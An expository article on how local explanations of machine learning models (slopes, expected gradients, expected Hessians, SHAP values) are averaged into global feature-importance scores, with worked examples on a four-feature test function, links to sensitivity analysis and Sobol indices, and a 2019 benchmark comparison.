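# Averaging local attributions into global feature effects: expected gradients, expected Hessians and SHAP

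## What is averaged when local explanations become a global score?

A global feature score is a single number for how much one input feature matters to a trained machine learning model across a population of inputs. Many such scores average local explanations, each covering one prediction, over a dataset. Practitioners use the scores to rank features, drop weak ones and check whether a model depends on an input that should be irrelevant. Two analysts can average explanations of the same model on the same data and still rank its features differently, because they may have chosen different local quantities, handled negative values differently or compared the predictions with different reference inputs.

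### Slopes, curvature and attributions

A model, for these purposes, is a function f that turns a list of numbers into one number, such as a predicted price. Each number in the list is a feature. A small artificial model with four features shows most of what can happen:

f = x1 + x2² + x3·x4

The four features are independent standard normal variables, so each has mean 0 and variance 1. At the input (2, −1, 1, −2), the output is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

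The partial derivative of f with respect to a feature is a slope, the change in output per unit of change in that feature, for a very small change while the other features stay fixed. In the example, the four slopes are 1, 2·x2, x4 and x3, which equal 1, −2, −2 and 1 at the input above. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to approximate a slope without calculus, which is to move the feature up and down by a small step h, subtract the two predictions and divide by 2h. With h = 0.1, x2 moves to −0.9 and −1.1, its squares are 0.81 and 1.21, and the estimated slope is (0.81 − 1.21)/0.2 = −2.

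The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives, the rates at which the slopes change. Its entry for x2 with itself is 2 everywhere, since the slope for x2 is 2·x2, which rises by 2 when x2 rises by 1. The entry for x3 with x4 is 1, because the slope for x3 is x4, and the entry for x4 with x3 is also 1. All other entries are 0. An entry for two different features is nonzero only where the slope for one depends on the value of the other, so it measures their interaction.

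A local attribution divides up a prediction instead of measuring a slope. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as a list of numbers, one per feature, that distributes the credit or blame for one prediction. Attributions are measured relative to a reference input, the baseline, and under many methods they satisfy completeness, which means they add up to the output minus the baseline output. With an all-zero baseline, where f = 0, the difference to divide up is 1. Feature x1 receives 2, x2 receives 1, and the −2 from the product splits evenly, −1 to x3 and −1 to x4. The even split follows from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the SHAP method on this rule.

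A feature's slope and attribution can have opposite signs. Here x2 has slope −2 and attribution +1, while x4 has slope +1 and attribution −1. The slope describes the effect of a small change from the feature's present value, whereas the attribution describes the effect of the present value relative to the baseline. They also have different units. In a model of house prices, the slope for floor area is in pounds per square metre and the attribution is in pounds.

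### The shared recipe

Whatever the local quantity, the route to a global score is much the same. Write a(x) for the local value of one feature at the input x. The analyst computes a(x) at many inputs, applies a transformation T to each value, and averages:

global score = average over x of T(a(x))

T can leave the value unchanged, take its absolute value or square it. The inputs x usually come from the training or test data, and their distribution may be called the explained distribution. Some authors then transform the average, for example by taking the absolute value of a signed average or the square root of an average of squares.

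Scholbeck and colleagues fit many methods into a scheme of this kind, whose final stage, aggregation, turns local effect estimates into a global one. They also note that the average slope over the observed data, introduced to machine learning as the "average input gradient", corresponds to the average marginal effect, and that statisticians have long used marginal effects. For Shapley values, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) defines the global score as a sum of local values over the input space, weighted by the data distribution.

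Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study how simulators' outputs respond to their inputs, have also faced the problem of signs. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) recounts that Morris averaged signed finite-difference slopes, called elementary effects, in 1991. Positive and negative effects could offset each other and misrepresent a factor's influence, so Campolongo and colleagues proposed averaging the absolute values in 2007. Slopes can also be squared before averaging. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes a learning method that rescales the input features by a matrix whose diagonal entries are mean squared gradients, which amplifies the features with steep slopes.

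*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) scores each channel or time point of a time series twice, once by the absolute value of the signed average and once by the mean absolute value. The first score is meant to play down features with mixed signs, and the second to pick out the most active features regardless of sign. The method cuts each ranking at its elbow, the point of diminishing returns, and keeps only the features that survive both cuts. A very active feature whose attributions cancel will normally fail the first cut.

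The global score depends on the distribution being explained as well as on the transformation. The slope of x2² is 2·x2, so its signed average is twice the mean of x2, which gives 0 for the standard normal population and 2 for a population centred on 1.

### Effect and importance

A feature's effect has a direction (which way the output moves when the feature changes) and a size (how far it moves), while its importance has only a size. Dropping the signs or squaring the values turns effects into importances and permanently loses the directions. This loss shows up in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which checks local and averaged SHAP values for features inside language models, on 100 sentences, against the change caused by removing a feature. The local values matched the direction of the change better, even when the comparison covered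 only features active in the sentence. They also ranked features by importance better, but that advantage did not hold up among active features alone.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that the more important of two features, measured by mean absolute SHAP value, can have no overall direction while the less important one has a clear direction. Their model is a·(X1² − E[X1²]) + c·X2, where E denotes the mean, the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and X1 is symmetric about zero. When a is large enough relative to c, X1 has the larger mean absolute SHAP value. But in the best linear fit to the model's output, the coefficient of X1 is the mean of X1 times the output, which is exactly 0 by symmetry, while the coefficient of X2 is c.

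Whether a signed average counts as an importance measure depends on how importance is defined. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, agree with earlier statisticians that an importance measure must be non-negative, because a feature cannot carry less than no information. *Null importance* (2026) is more permissive and treats feature importance as a family of questions, each with its own definition of an irrelevant feature. This approach suits the averages here, since each is zero under a different condition. A signed average slope of zero means that the slopes balance out over the population. A mean absolute slope of zero is a far stronger condition, because for a smooth model it requires the slope to be zero throughout the region where the data lie.

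### Two expectations and four names

In this literature, "expected" means "averaged", and the average can be over either explained inputs or baselines (reference inputs). Averaging over explained inputs produces a global score. If the average is over baselines, the result is still a local attribution for one prediction, but it doesn't depend on a single, perhaps arbitrary, baseline.

The choice of baselines can change an attribution substantially. With the all-zero baseline, x2 received 1 at the input (2, −1, 1, −2). Averaging over baselines from the standard normal distribution instead gives x2 an attribution of 0, because its own square is 1 and the squares of the baselines also average 1. The other three attributions stay at 2, −1 and −1. This agrees with a theorem about independent features. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli,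 Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single baseline at the mean gives the same attributions as the whole distribution if the model is multilinear, meaning linear in each feature while the others stay fixed. The terms x1 and x3·x4 meet that condition, but x2² does not.

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that SHAP values for a whole background distribution are the average of the SHAP values for its individual baselines. The background is therefore part of the definition of SHAP values. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that, as a result, a random sample of the training data and a cluster summary of the same data may have different target values, so more computation won't necessarily make the two agree.

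A global score built from such attributions contains both averages, one inside the other:

global score = average over x of T(average over baselines x′ of a(x, x′))

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) lists one distribution for masking, which fills in the features that an explanation leaves out, and a separate one for the behaviour under study. The result also depends on when T is applied. For x2 at the input above, averaging over baselines and then taking the absolute value gives 0, while taking absolute values before averaging gives about 0.97. The usual mean absolute SHAP value takes the absolute value after computing each local attribution, so whatever cancels inside an attribution stays cancelled. Amoukou and Brunel describe a similar loss within the Shapley calculation, where a feature that influences a prediction can end up near zero because its contributions to different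 groups of features offset one another.

The terminology does not reflect this distinction. In *Feature learning as alignment* (2024), the "expected gradient outer product" is a mean over data inputs of products of slopes. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) use "expected gradients" for a local attribution method that accumulates slopes along the line from a baseline to the input and averages over baselines. Two of their training penalties also use an average across samples, the mean absolute attribution of each feature, but they give it no special name.

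Like "expected gradients", the term "expected Hessian" has two meanings. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2019) uses it for the average of a second derivative over the data. The paper presents the signed version as an extension of an "expected gradient method" that aggregates marginal effects, and cites Erion and colleagues for that method. The citation mixes the two senses of "expected gradients", because the method of that name averages over baselines and gives each input a separate explanation. The first-order counterpart of Cui's signed average is the plain mean of the slopes over the data. The training penalties do average across inputs, but only after the signs have been removed, so they are not the counterpart either. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) applied expected gradients to itself and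 named the resulting local interaction score Expected Hessians.

"Average gradient" and "average Hessian" are safer names for the means over the data. Computed for the example function, with standard normal baselines where the method needs them, the four quantities differ:

| Name | The average runs over | What comes out | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | data inputs | one number per feature | 1 for x1 |
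| Expected gradients (Erion and colleagues) | baselines | one number per feature and input | 2 for x1 at (2, −1, 1, −2) |
| Average Hessian (the "expected Hessian" of Cui and colleagues) | data inputs | one number per pair of features | 1 for x3 and x4 |
| Expected Hessians (Janizek and colleagues) | baselines | one number per pair and input | −0.5 for x3 and x4 at (2, −1, 1, −2) |

### How the three averages compare

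For any set of local values A, the averages always fall in the same order:

|mean of A| ≤ mean of |A| ≤ √(mean of A²)

The first inequality holds because every value of A lies between −|A| and |A|, so the mean of A lies between the means of −|A| and |A|. The second holds because the variance of |A|, which equals the mean of A² minus the square of the mean of |A|, cannot be negative. Suppose the local values at four inputs are 3, 1, −1 and −1. Their mean is 0.5, their mean absolute value is 1.5 and their root mean square is √3, about 1.73. The first inequality becomes an equality only if no two values have opposite signs, and the second only if all the values have the same absolute value. The root mean square is the largest of the three because squaring gives extra weight to rare large values.

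Dividing the first average by the second gives a measure of sign consistency:

r = |mean of A| / mean of |A|

The ratio r is 1 when the sign never changes and 0 when the positive and negative values cancel exactly. In between, values of the dominant sign make up a share (1 + r)/2 of the total magnitude. For the four values above, r is 1/3, so the share is 2/3, which matches the positive values' contribution of 4 out of 6. Half of these inputs have negative values, but the share depends on magnitudes, not on the number of inputs with each sign. If all the local values are zero, r is undefined.

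Sensitivity analysts have long used a measure closely related to r. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) notes that when all elementary effects share a sign, their mean absolute value equals the absolute value of their mean, which is the case r = 1. It then classifies inputs by q, the standard deviation of the effects divided by their mean absolute value. An input counts as almost linear if q is below 0.1, monotonic (the output moves in one direction only) from 0.1 to 0.5, almost monotonic from 0.5 to 1, and markedly non-monotonic or involved in interactions above 1. Because the root mean square of the effects is never smaller than their mean absolute value, r² is at least 1 − q². A q under 0.5 therefore guarantees an r above 0.86, so at least 93% of the total magnitude comes from effects of one sign. This is close to monotonic behaviour but does not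 prove it.

A feature can have a low r even when its effect is the same at every input. The slope of x1 is 1 everywhere, so r = 1 for its slopes. Its attribution against standard normal baselines is x1 itself, which is positive for half of the population and negative for the other half, so r = 0 for its attributions. The sign changes only because x1 is above the baseline mean for some inputs and below it for others. Anyone who quotes the ratio therefore has to state which local quantity it was computed from.

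### Why the example has three terms

For the linear term x1, all three averages of the slope equal 1. The positive and negative slopes of the squared term x2² cancel, so its signed average slope is zero, as it is for a feature that the model ignores. But its mean absolute slope is not zero, and its second derivative is 2 everywhere.

The slopes also balance out in the product x3·x4, but there the sign of the slope of x3 depends on x4, whereas the sign of the slope of x2 depends on x2 itself. A plot of the output against x2 alone would therefore show the U-shape, while a plot of the average output against x3 alone would be flat. The dependence on x3 is visible only in the mixed second derivative or when x3 and x4 are examined together. Herbinger and colleagues use a similar case, a model with the term 3·X1·X2 in which X2 is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The effect of X1 on its own averages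 to zero over the whole population, but it is 3·X1 in the half where X2 is 1 and −3·X1 in the half where X2 is −1.

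## What does the average gradient of a model measure?

The average gradient for a feature, the mean of its slopes over the data, equals the rate at which the mean prediction changes when the feature rises by the same small amount h at every input:

E[∂f/∂xj] = rate of change of E[f(X with h added to Xj)] at h = 0

In the running example, f = x1 + x2² + x3·x4, adding h to every x1 raises the mean prediction by h, so the average gradient for x1 is 1. Adding h to every x2 changes the mean of x2² from 1 to 1 + h², which has slope 0 at h = 0, so the average gradient for x2 is 0. The signed slopes for x3 and x4 also average 0.

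The average slope of a model over a population is the slope of a blurred version of the model. *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (Raanes, Stordal and Lorentzen, 2023) describes an optimisation method for expensive simulators, such as models of oil reservoirs, that follows an estimated average gradient and so implicitly optimises the blurred function. The paper illustrates the method on a test function covered in cosine ripples. Blurring cos(2πu) with a normal distribution of standard deviation 1 shrinks the ripple by a factor of about 370 million, although the original ripple has a mean absolute slope of 4. A model can therefore be steep almost everywhere and still have an average gradient of practically zero.

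### Average marginal effects

Economists and social scientists call the average gradient the average marginal effect. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from two quantities with similar names. In a model of disease risk, the average marginal effect of age is the mean slope of predicted risk with respect to age over all patients. The marginal effect at the mean is the slope for one hypothetical patient with the average value of every feature, and the marginal effect at representative values is the slope for a patient whose feature values the analyst has chosen.

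At the mean input, where all four features are 0, the slopes of the example function are also 1, 0, 0 and 0. They match the average gradient because each slope is a linear function of the inputs, and the average of a linear function is its value at the average input. Most models lack this property. For example, the slope of x³ is zero at 0 and positive everywhere else. For a standard normal feature, its average marginal effect is 3, but its marginal effect at the mean is 0.

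Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, nevertheless build a neural network around the marginal effect at the mean. The network standardises the features and multiplies each linear coefficient βj by 1 + gj, where gj is a learned function of the other features that equals 0 when they are all at their means. The marginal effect at the mean is then exactly βj. Xu and colleagues accept that this measure can miss a feature's relevance in highly nonlinear models, but argue that their design avoids such cases. The design does not rule out all of them. With β3 = 0.01 and g3 = 100·x4, the network contains the term 0.01·x3 + x3·x4, so x3 has a marginal effect at the mean of 0.01 even though its interaction with x4 is as strong as in the running example.

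Scholbeck and colleagues want analysts to replace derivatives entirely with forward differences, the change in prediction when a feature rises by a stated amount. For a decision tree, whose output is constant between jumps, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, but a forward difference can cross a jump. The two methods can also give different answers for a smooth model. Raising x2 by one unit changes x2² by 2·x2 + 1, which averages 1, whereas the average derivative is 0. Lowering x2 by one unit also raises the output by 1 on average, so this number reflects curvature rather than direction. Scholbeck and colleagues object to a single global average of either kind and prefer separate averages for regions where the effect is similar. Accumulated local effects, another common method, averages changes within narrow ranges of a feature.

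Econometricians also use the average gradient to estimate coefficients when the shape of a relationship is unknown. Stoker (1986), in *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients*, studied single-index models, in which the expected outcome is F(α + β1·x1 + … + βd·xd) for some unknown function F. The slope for feature j is βj times the derivative of F, which is the same for every feature at a given input. The average slope is therefore βj times a constant shared by all features, so the average gradients have the same ratios as the coefficients if that constant is not zero. Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients*, weighted each slope by the density of the data at that point, which leaves the ratios unchanged. The statistical properties of their estimator do not depend on assuming a particular form for the regression function or the data distribution.

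### Stein's lemma and linear regression

When the inputs are normally distributed, the average gradient equals the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the model, where "best" means the smallest mean squared error. This result is Stein's lemma. For one feature X with mean μ, variance σ² and density p, the derivative of the density is p′(x) = −(x − μ)·p(x)/σ². For a function g that does not grow too fast, integration by parts gives

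E[g′(X)] = ∫ g′(x)·p(x) dx = −∫ g(x)·p′(x) dx = E[g(X)·(X − μ)]/σ² = Cov(g(X), X)/σ²

The boundary terms vanish because the density falls to zero in both tails. The last expression is the ordinary least-squares slope from a regression of g(X) on X. For several features with covariance matrix C, which may be correlated, Raanes and colleagues give the corresponding formula:

E[∇f(X)] = C⁻¹·Cov(X, f(X))

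Here ∇f is the list of partial derivatives, and the right-hand side is the list of least-squares coefficients. An analyst can therefore estimate the average gradient of a model whose derivatives are unavailable by running it on random normal inputs and fitting a linear regression to the outputs.

For the example function, the covariance of the output with x1 is 1. Its covariance with x2 is the mean of x2³, which is 0, and its covariances with x3 and x4 are 0 by symmetry. The best linear approximation is 1 + x1, where the constant comes from the mean of x2². It accounts for a variance of 1 out of the model's total of 4. The average gradient misses the same effects as the linear fit, and with normal inputs it gives no information beyond the fitted coefficients.

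For other distributions the regression slope is still an average of slopes, but with different weights. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, prove this for a single regressor under weaker conditions than earlier work required. The rise in g up to the point X is the accumulation of its slopes at all points x below X. The covariance of g(X) with X is therefore an accumulation of g′(x) multiplied by Cov(1{X ≥ x}, X), where 1{X ≥ x} is 1 if X is at least x and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the variance of X gives the weights:

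regression slope = ∫ ω(x)·g′(x) dx, with ω(x) = Cov(1{X ≥ x}, X)/Var(X)

The weights are never negative, integrate to 1 and peak at the mean of X. For a normal feature they equal the density, which recovers Stein's lemma. For a feature uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 they are 6·x·(1 − x), so gradients near the middle count more than those near the ends. The average gradient of x³ on that interval is 1, while the regression slope is 0.9.

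Estimating the weights can show which part of the data dominates a regression. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller did this for four published series of shocks to US government spending. Two of the series, which measure news about future defence spending, contain a large positive outlier at the start of the Korean War, and more of their weight falls on positive shocks than on negative ones. A regression slope based on either series therefore mainly reflects the effects of military build-ups rather than cuts.

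Because no weight is negative, the regression slope of an increasing function cannot be negative. A more flexible regression may not have this property. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that if the regression includes a squared term and the regressor is standard normal, the fitted curve has slope E[g′(X)] + x·E[g″(X)] at x. If g is increasing but its average second derivative is negative, the fitted slope is negative for large enough x.

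### Elementary effects and absolute slopes

Morris introduced elementary effects to screen the inputs of a slow simulator with few runs. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) describes the procedure. The analyst scales each of d inputs to run from 0 to 1 and divides that range into a few levels. Starting from each of R random grid points, the analyst moves one input at a time by a fixed step Δ and divides the change in output by Δ to get an elementary effect. The design needs R·(d + 1) runs, so 20 inputs and 10 starting points take 210 runs.

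Morris computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each input's elementary effects. A large μ indicates a strong overall influence, while a large σ indicates a curved effect or an interaction with other inputs. With slopes in place of finite differences, x2 in the running example has μ = 0 and σ = 2, so an analyst who reads both numbers will notice x2. The mean absolute elementary effect of Campolongo and colleagues reveals x2 without σ. Sudret and Mai (2014) write this measure as μ* in *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions*.

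The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), about 0.80. The mean absolute slopes in the example are therefore 1 for x1, 1.60 for x2 and 0.80 each for x3 and x4, which shows that all four features matter.

Morris's step is a sizeable part of the input's range, and Kucherenko and Iooss criticise the method for misrepresenting effects on a much finer scale. For example, if a ripple repeats exactly once per step, every elementary effect is zero. Derivative-based global sensitivity measures replace the large step with a derivative, or with a very small step that approximates one, and sample from the whole input distribution instead of a grid. The most widely used measure averages the squared slopes.

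### Squared slopes and the total Sobol index

Mean squared slopes owe much of their appeal to a link with variance. If the features are independent, a model splits uniquely into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair and so on, such that all the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output. A feature's total Sobol index is the combined variance of every term that contains the feature, divided by the variance of the output. Without the division it is an unnormalised total index, which equals the variance that remains, on average, when all the other features are known:

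Dj = E[Var(f(X) | all features except Xj)]

The example splits into 1 + x1 + (x2² − 1) + x3·x4. The three varying terms have variances 1, 2 and 1, so the unnormalised total indices of x1 to x4 are 1, 2, 1 and 1. Dividing by the total variance of 4 gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. These add up to 1.25 because the interaction counts towards both x3 and x4.

Estimating total indices directly can take very many model runs. A Poincaré inequality offers a cheaper upper bound. For a function g of one variable X, it has the form

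Var(g(X)) ≤ C·E[g′(X)²]

The constant C depends only on the distribution of X. To apply the inequality to a model, hold every feature except Xj fixed, so that f becomes a function of Xj alone. The inequality then bounds the variance of the output under those conditions. Averaging both sides over the other features gives

Dj ≤ Cj·E[(∂f/∂xj)²]

A mean squared slope that is small relative to the constant therefore guarantees a small total index. The argument requires independent features, because otherwise the distribution of Xj, and therefore the constant, would depend on the values of the other features. Kucherenko and Iooss list C = σ² for a normal feature, (b − a)²/π² for a feature uniform between a and b, and 4/λ² for an exponential feature with rate λ. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended the bound from uniform and normal features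 to a large class of continuous distributions.

For standard normal features the inequality has a short proof. Lüthen, Roustant and colleagues (2023), in *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions*, write the model as a sum of coefficients times products of Hermite polynomials. These are polynomials scaled to have variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with each other under the normal distribution. Let c be the coefficient of a product in which xj appears with degree n. Then

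Dj = sum of c² over all products that contain xj

E[(∂f/∂xj)²] = sum of n·c² over the same products

Since n is at least 1, the second sum is at least as large as the first. They are equal only if no product contains xj with a degree above 1, which means the model is linear in xj when the other features are fixed. The example function is linear in x1, x3 and x4 in this sense. For x2, the varying part x2² − 1 is √2 times the Hermite polynomial of degree 2, so c² = 2, the index is 2 and the mean squared slope is 2·2 = 4.

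| Quantity | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average slope | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute slope | 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared slope | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Unnormalised total Sobol index | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The mean absolute slope ranks x1 above x3 and x4, although all three have the same total index. The slopes of x3 and x4 vary in size, and squaring gives more weight to large slopes, which brings x3 and x4 level with x1.

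The Hermite expansion also gives the signed average a place in this comparison. It equals the coefficient of the product that contains xj alone, with degree 1, so its square is just one term in the sum for Dj. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, prove the corresponding lower bound for normal features. Together, the two bounds enclose the index:

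σ²·(signed average slope)² ≤ Dj ≤ σ²·(mean squared slope)

For x2 the limits are 0 and 4, and the true value of 2 is halfway between them. So we can conclude that a feature matters if its signed average is large, and that it doesn't matter much if its mean squared slope is small. A small mean absolute slope can also show that a feature doesn't matter much if the slopes have a known maximum size M, because the mean squared slope is at most M times the mean absolute slope.

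A feature can have a large mean squared slope and still be unimportant. For a standard normal feature x, the function 0.1·sin(100·x) has a mean squared slope of about 50 but a variance of only about 0.005. Kucherenko and Iooss therefore recommend using squared slopes to find inputs that an analyst can hold constant. They warn that for highly nonlinear models, ranking the influential inputs by squared slopes may give a different order from ranking them by total Sobol indices.

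Lamboni and colleagues tested the bound on a standard function of 20 inputs with uniform, normal, exponential and other distributions. Only the first ten inputs had much influence. The bounds on the normalised total index for the eleventh to fourteenth inputs were all 0.014 or lower, which correctly showed that these inputs were unimportant. For the third input, which was exponential, the actual index was 0.165, but the bound was 7.98, which is uninformative because a total index cannot exceed 1.

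Both the proof and the interpretation depend on the features being independent. Suppose a model uses only x1, but the data contain another feature, x2, that is strongly correlated with x1. The model's slope with respect to x2 is zero everywhere, yet knowing x2 helps predict the model's output. A squared slope measures how the model responds to a feature, which can differ greatly from how much of the output's variation is associated with that feature when features are dependent.

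### Units and rescaling

Slopes are not directly comparable across features with different units. If a house-price model adds £3,000 per square metre of floor area and £10,000 per bathroom, the larger number does not make bathrooms more important. Measuring the area in square centimetres would divide its slope by 10,000 without changing any prediction. The usual remedy is to multiply a signed or absolute average by the feature's standard deviation, and a squared average by its variance. With standard deviations of 30 square metres and 0.7 bathrooms, the slopes become £90,000 and £7,000 per standard deviation.

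In the test by Lamboni and colleagues, the second input had a mean squared slope of 2,857 and the ninth had 2,250, so the second ranked higher on raw scores. However, the second input had a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the ninth was uniform between 0 and 1. Multiplying by the Poincaré constants and dividing by the output variance gave bounds of 0.029 for the second input and 0.230 for the ninth, close to their actual total indices of 0.029 and 0.192.

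Standardisation makes the scores comparable, but it also makes them depend on how much each feature varies in the population. In a town where all the houses have nearly the same floor area, the rescaled score for area would be small even if the price per square metre were the same as elsewhere. Someone who wants to know how much an extension would change a house's price needs the unscaled slope.

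### Saturation

A model is saturated in a feature when the output has levelled off, so that small further changes in the feature have almost no effect. For example, tanh(100·x) is close to −1 for negative x and close to 1 for positive x, with a steep rise around 0. If x is standard normal, the slope is below 0.02 at about 96% of inputs, even though the sign of x determines almost the entire output. The average gradient over the population is still about 0.80, but almost all of it comes from the remaining 4% of inputs. A random sample of 50 inputs has about a 13% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimated average would be close to zero.

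In *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023) raise the related concern that a feature with low slopes at most inputs and high slopes at a few can receive a misleadingly low importance. They compute a family of averages that ranges from the mean absolute slope to the maximum, with increasing weight on large values. A feature with slope 10 at 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere has a mean absolute slope of 0.1, a root mean square of 1 and a maximum of 10. For a feature with slope 1 everywhere, all three are 1, so the root mean square alone would not distinguish the two features.

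These averages only help if some of the data lie where the model is steep. Suppose the model is tanh(5·x) and the feature forms two equally large clusters, centred on −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.1. The output is close to −1 in one cluster and 1 in the other, so its variance is nearly 1. But almost every slope at the data is below 0.02, so the signed, absolute and squared averages are all close to zero. This is consistent with the Poincaré bound, because its constant becomes enormous when the density nearly vanishes between two large groups. The formula that Lamboni and colleagues use gives a constant above 10⁴² here.

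Linear regression handles this case better, with a slope of about 0.99, because the weights of Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller cover the gap between the clusters, where the model rises, as well as the clusters themselves. The average gradient and the best linear coefficient are equal for normal inputs, by Stein's lemma, but they are very different for data like these. A local method can also detect the rise if it compares an input in one cluster with a baseline in the other instead of using only the slope at the input.

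## How do expected gradients and SHAP explain a single prediction?

Expected gradients and SHAP both take the difference between one prediction and an average baseline prediction and divide it among the features. Expected gradients accumulates slopes along straight lines from the baselines to the input. SHAP switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. The two methods agree on the running example, f = x1 + x2² + x3·x4, but can differ on other functions.

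### Integrated gradients

Expected gradients extends an earlier method, integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* partly to deal with saturation. One of their examples is a small network whose output equals x for inputs from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the slope for a feature along the way, and multiplies by the total change in the feature:

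IGj(x, x′) = (xj − x′j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xj(x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. In the small network, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1. For the model tanh(5·x) with two clusters of data, a line from −1 to 1 crosses the steep rise between the clusters, and the feature's attribution is the whole change in the output, almost 2.

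Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference in output, f(x) − f(x′). At each point of the line, the slopes multiplied by the changes in the features add up to the rate at which the output changes with α, and integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives this difference. A computer approximates the integral by averaging slopes at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to approximate it within 5%, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference in output.

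For the running example and an all-zero baseline, the four slopes at α·x are 1, 2·α·x2, α·x4 and α·x3. Their averages along the line are 1, x2, x4/2 and x3/2, so the attributions are x1, x2², x3·x4/2 and x3·x4/2.

Because of the factor xj − x′j, a feature that has its baseline value receives an attribution of exactly 0, however much the model depends on it. For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because it contains no objects. Every black pixel in the input then scores 0, and Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, describe a score near 0 as a sign that the feature did not influence the output. In the 2021 journal version of their paper, Erion and colleagues note that the empty space at the top of a handwritten 4 helps to distinguish it from a 9, but integrated gradients with a black baseline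 cannot highlight that space.

The running example has the same problem at x2 = 0. There, x2² takes its lowest possible value, 1 below its population mean, yet x2 gets an attribution of 0 with the all-zero baseline.

### Averaging over baselines

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with a distribution D of baselines and averages the integrated gradients. Erion and colleagues write both averages, over baselines and over points on the line, as one expectation:

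EGj(x) = E[(xj − x′j) · ∂f/∂xj(x′ + α·(x − x′))], with x′ drawn from D and α uniform between 0 and 1

This form leads directly to a sampling algorithm:

1. Draw a baseline x′ from the training data and a number α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the slopes at the point x′ + α·(x − x′) and multiply each by xj − x′j.
3. Repeat many times and average the products for each feature.

Suppose that for the input (2, −1, 1, −2) the first draw is the baseline (1, 0, 2, 1) with α = 0.25. The point on the line is (1.25, −0.25, 1.75, 0.25), where the slopes are 1, −0.5, 0.25 and 1.75. The changes from baseline to input are 1, −1, −1 and −3, so the products are 1, 0.5, −0.25 and −5.25. They add up to −4, whereas the outputs at the input and this baseline differ by −2. A single draw therefore need not satisfy completeness. The exact average over all draws does, and the attributions then add up to the prediction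 minus the mean prediction over the baselines:

sum of EGj(x) = f(x) − E[f(X′)]

We get the exact attributions for the running example by computing integrated gradients for a general baseline x′ and averaging over baselines. For x2 the integral gives x2² − x′2². The mean of x′2² is 1 under a standard normal distribution, so x2 receives x2² − 1. For x3 the integral gives (x3 − x′3)·(x4 + x′4)/2. After expansion, every term that contains a baseline value averages to 0, which leaves x3·x4/2. By the same argument, x4 receives x3·x4/2 and x1 receives x1. At x2 = 0 the attribution for x2 is now −1 instead of 0.

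### The 2019 benchmark

In 2019, Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients, plain gradients and random scores on synthetic data. The data had 60 normally distributed features, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and the target was a linear function of the features. They used 900 training examples and 100 test examples for each model, and 200 baselines for expected gradients.

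Each metric measures how the model's output or performance changes as features are hidden in the order that an attribution method ranks them. The 18 metrics combine two tests (keeping or removing the top-ranked features), three rankings (by positive, negative or absolute attribution) and three ways to hide a value (replacing it with the feature's mean, a resampled value or an imputed one). Higher scores are better. The table shows three of the metrics that replace hidden values with the feature's mean.

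| Metric | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Remove positive | 3.612 | 3.539 | 0.035 | −0.053 |
| Remove absolute | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.729 | 0.400 |

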